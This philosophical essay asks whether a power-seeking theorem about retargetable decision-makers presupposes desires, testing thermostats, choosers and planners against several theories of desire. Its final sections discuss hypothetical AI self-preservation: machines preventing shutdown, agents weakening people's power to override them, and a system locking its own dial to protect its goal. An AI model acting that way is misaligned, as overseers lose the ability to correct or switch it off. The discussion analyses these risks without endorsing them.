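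The theorem gives the same result at every point on this scale. A water tank with three levels on its dial is retargetable by two permutations, and so is the enriched heating system if it has three settings. We therefore can't infer from the strength of the tendency how much of a desire the setting is.

Jonathan Bennett thinks Dennett attributes wants to too many things. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he considers a thermostat that supposedly wants a room to be at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes at 66 and opens at 70, and that single mechanism explains everything it does, so Bennett concludes that the explanation in terms of wants is false. He thinks a genuine want has to unify behaviour that no single mechanism covers, as when an animal runs, digs or swims after food in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. Someone who knows what the animal wants can predict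 that it will go after a rabbit in some way.

A dial lets the thermostat pursue three temperatures instead of one, but this does not help it pass Bennett's test. He specifies in a footnote that cases count as one kind if they differ only in the settings of a few parameters. The same mechanism handles all three settings, since the switch closes slightly below whatever number is on the dial. On his account, a parameter can therefore make a system fully retargetable without giving it desires.

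McCarthy's partial answer to this was that thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, but the same description in terms of beliefs fits all of them. That is a good reason to use the description for thermostats in general, but it doesn't meet Bennett's condition, which concerns the behaviour of one particular system.

Christopher Peacocke, another philosopher, objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies would not count as having wants under this condition. Bennett accepts that result if a single kind of stimulus always sets off the same movement, but the creature meets the condition if many different clues set it off.

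### Acting on beliefs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theories define desire by its effect on action. On the simplest of these, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A thermostat set to 20 degrees meets this definition, but so does a person disposed to stutter, who usually doesn't want to. On a more careful version, which the philosopher Michael Smith defends, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, likewise describes an account that characterises desire by the role it plays together with belief, and not by any feeling.

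The thermostat fails the more careful test because it has no beliefs about what its switch does. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would turn the cooler on when the room fell below 20 degrees and leave it running as the room got colder. A planner that stores utilities and uses a map to look up the outcome of each move would pass, because if someone corrected the map, it would choose different moves to reach the same outcome.

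Even then, the utilities are only part of the desire. The other part is the rule that uses them, since a minimiser with the same utilities and map would head for the opposite outcome.

Philosophers also distinguish desires from beliefs by their "direction of fit". A belief is true if it matches the world, while a desire is fulfilled if the world comes to match it. A thermostat has both directions of fit. When the room is at 18 degrees and the dial is at 20, the thermometer's reading adjusts to match the room, and the heater warms the room to match the dial.

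That contrast is causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a normative reading, on which beliefs *ought* to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. The only apparent reason a room ought to be at 20 degrees is that its occupants want it to be. The thermostat's setting would then have a desire's direction of fit only because it stands in for the occupants' desires.

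*Pleasure and Desire* disputes the usual picture. On its view, desires represent, correctly or incorrectly, how valuable the available options are. They contribute to a calculation of expected value, and only the resulting intention is like a command. The set point would then resemble an intention more than a desire, and a planner's utilities would be closer to desires. But the utilities still differ from desires, because in the theorem no arrangement of them is more correct than another. If they could be right or wrong, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's might turn a correct estimate into a mistake.

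Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks when a state that shapes what a system does also represents something. On this account, a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is only a trigger and doesn't represent a command to contract. A representation has to be able to bring about an outcome through different behaviours, so that it can explain how the system reaches that outcome when conditions change. The chooser's number is a trigger by this standard, since each number sets off one fixed turn. The set point is a borderline case because it produces only two behaviours, heating in a cold room and no heating in a warm one. The set point of a controller that could also close a window or draw the curtains would meet the standard more easily.

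### Learning, selection and feeling

Other theories look at a state's origin or its role in the system's learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan and Papineau hold that a desire's biological function is to produce action, even if it fails to produce any. A set point has no biological function, though its designers gave it a purpose.

*The Nature of Consciousness* applies a related distinction by the philosopher Fred Dretske to the thermostat. The thermostat turns on the furnace at a given moment because the temperature has just dropped, but it responds to such drops this way because people built it to. In plants and animals, evolution supplies the second kind of cause.

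Whether a desire needs such a history is disputed. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, reports that Dennett ties a machine's desires to what its owners want it for, and an animal's to what evolution selected its features for. On that view, the number 20 expresses the household's desire, and turning the dial just gives the machine a new instruction. Bennett objects that people understood animals in terms of wants for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He thinks an animal's wants depend on how it would behave in various environments. The theorem fits his view insofar as it ignores history, since a thermostat that came together by accident would have the same three settings and the same tendency.

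On Timothy Schroeder's account, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. An ordinary thermostat doesn't learn, so its set point isn't a desire. A controller that learned when to start heating, and was rewarded when the room was at 20 degrees by seven o'clock, would come much closer to having one.

This theory has an unexpected implication for reward functions. A program that checks whether a game player holds the key, and adjusts the player's network accordingly, uses a representation of having the key to drive learning. If we count the program and the network as one system, then on this theory the system wants the key throughout training, whatever the finished player goes on to pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theory can seem odd because it allows a creature that can neither move nor feel to have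 desires.

The remaining accounts require feeling. Galen Strawson holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it seems not to be. Carolyn Morillo identifies desires with episodes of pleasure, which she identifies with events in the brain's reward system. We have no reason to think a thermostat feels anything when the room reaches 20 degrees, and adding settings to the dial wouldn't give it feelings. The thermostat also fails to meet Di Paolo's requirement of a body that has to maintain itself.

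Strawson also thinks we can conceive of creatures that feel pleasure and displeasure but have no disposition to act. Such a creature might long for sunshine, and changing its desire to one for rain would not affect the weather or anything else. So a system can have desires even if changing them would not redirect any outcome.

### Has the theorem removed the desire?

On these accounts, whether a parameter counts as a desire depends on the parameter. The table compares the chooser's number and the thermostat's set point with the utilities of a planner that consults a map.

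| What a desire requires | Chooser's number | Set point | Planner's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place in the most economical description of the system's beliefs and goals | no | on one of two descriptions | yes |
| Predictions that improve on what we already knew | no | a few | yes |
| Behaviour that no single mechanism explains | no | no | if it has varied ways to reach an outcome |
| Action guided by beliefs about what leads to what | no | no | yes |
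| A role in driving reward-based learning | no | no | only if it learns from them |
| Pleasure or displeasure | no | no | only if it can feel |

The chooser's number isn't a desire on any of these accounts of desire, yet the theorem covers the chooser. The general result therefore doesn't just rename desire, because it holds in cases that involve no desire.

The set point counts as a desire on undemanding accounts of desire, but not on more demanding ones. Critics complained that the arguments anthropomorphize machines by crediting them with desires they may well lack. That complaint loses its force on the undemanding accounts, because if even a thermostat has desires, it is no mistake to say that a machine has them.

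The critic's objection is strongest for the planner. On the most widely held kind of theory of desire, the planner's utilities and the rule that uses them together are a desire, even without feelings. Calling the utilities "parameters" here therefore does rename part of a desire, although the proof uses only swaps of the utilities.

### A setting that nothing uses

Every candidate for a desire so far has been something the system uses, but the theorem doesn't require this. A heater with no thermostat, for example, might run all the time and keep a room 20 degrees warmer than the air outside. If the outdoor temperature is −5, 0 or 5 degrees, the room settles at 15, 20 or 25. An analyst who takes the outdoor temperature as the parameter will find the same two swaps and the same two-to-one tendency, but nobody would call that temperature the heater's desire.

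The thermostat compares the room's temperature with its set point and acts on the difference. The constant heater doesn't do this, so it can't make up for a disturbance such as an open window. The conveyor belt that carried the vase can't correct for disturbances either.

A system can also use a setting that nobody can vary. Suppose a factory sells thermostats without dials, each fixed at 15, 20 or 25 degrees. An analyst can treat the choice of model as the parameter and count as before. But the permutations now compare different thermostats, and one set to 20 degrees will keep that setting for as long as it works. Its set point is as good a candidate for a desire as that of a thermostat with a dial. The other two settings belong to other machines, much as the swapped values in Thorstad's example would have belonged to a different person.

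It may be unclear whether a trained system has a separate setting to vary. McCarthy ran into a similar difficulty when he tried to define an output as deliberate if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. This test requires changing the intentions while holding everything else fixed, and he pointed out that such a clean separation usually exists only in an approximate model of the world. A thermostat dial avoids the problem because someone can turn it without touching the thermometer. In a trained network, changing what the system pursues might also change its knowledge or its ability to act. A permutation of its goals might then exist only in the analyst's model, and the count would describe that model more than the network.

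### How goals come back into the theorem

People who describe the theorem often bring back the desires that its definitions leave out. Even the paper's abstract says that various decision-making procedures "incentivize agents to seek power". An incentive appeals to an agent's interests, and neither the thermostat nor the numbered chooser has any. Turner and Tadepalli prove only that certain choices are more common across settings, which is true of both the thermostat and the chooser.

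When Turner shared the paper online, he wrote that its results are informative about decision-makers that "care about things", which he explained as deciding on the basis of, for instance, how many diamonds or paperclips a decision leads to. This sense of caring doesn't involve feelings, but it still covers fewer systems than the theorem does. The planner cares in this sense, but the thermostat doesn't, because it reacts to the present temperature and not to what its switch will lead to. Turner's remark is best read as a claim about where the theorem is useful. He thought that the usual concerns about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided, and he hesitated to share the result because he feared it would encourage them.

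*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) goes further and builds a goal into the definition, describing retargetable decision-makers as "those whose objective can be re-parameterized across a family of goals". This definition fits the planner and, on one of McCarthy's descriptions, the thermostat, but not the numbered chooser or the random one, which have no objective to re-parameterise. Clark does note that the tendency holds across many objectives and is not a fact about any particular agent. Still, a reader who knew the theorem only from this description would reasonably conclude that it assumes goals and that its critics were right.

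### Does only behaviour matter?

One could reply that none of this affects the danger, because a machine that prevents people from switching it off does the same damage whether it wants to stay on or merely behaves as if it did. Clark argues roughly this. The paper's argument doesn't require an agent to be sentient or evil, only that its behaviour closely approximates the maximisation of some objective.

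The reply is right that a machine's feelings make no difference to the harm it causes. If a machine took over a power station, people would lose electricity whether or not it felt pleasure in doing so. The reply is also right that researchers can test for dangerous behaviour without first agreeing on a theory of desire.

But nobody has yet seen the behaviour that matters most, and predicting it usually requires some idea of what produces it. McCarthy makes this point by imagining a determined behaviourist who tries to understand a computer by defining each of its qualities through its behaviour. He thinks the attempt would get nowhere. To make predictions worth testing, the behaviourist would have to suppose that the machine had a memory, an arithmetic unit and other parts that can't be seen from outside.

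Clark's own argument relies on more than observed behaviour. It holds that people's power to override an agent lowers the agent's chances of achieving almost any goal, which gives the agent a reason to weaken that power. This follows only if the agent has consistent and complete preferences, treats its objective as settled, and reasons well about its own goals. Clark accepts that the argument doesn't cover an agent with incomplete preferences, and that an agent uncertain about its objective may, under certain conditions, prefer to let people override it. Whether an agent regards its objective as settled is a fact about its state of mind, at least in the functional sense. Two agents that differ in this respect could behave alike for years, until someone tried to intervene.

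An ordinary thermostat never resists a change of setting, because it can't detect a hand reaching for the dial and couldn't stop it if it did. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems to protect their utility functions from change, because with different ones they would stop working towards their present goals. A heating system with the eye and general knowledge that Dennett imagines could see the hand and foresee that it would lead to a room at 25 degrees. Omohundro's reasoning could apply to that system if it could also lock its own dial.

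The thermostat's next action would depend on which of McCarthy's two descriptions was true of it. It would have a reason to lock the dial if its goal was a room at 20 degrees, but not if its goal was a room that was OK, with the dial determining what counted as OK. Thermostats with either goal would heat the room identically until someone reached for the dial, and by the theorem's count, two of the three settings on each would lead to B.
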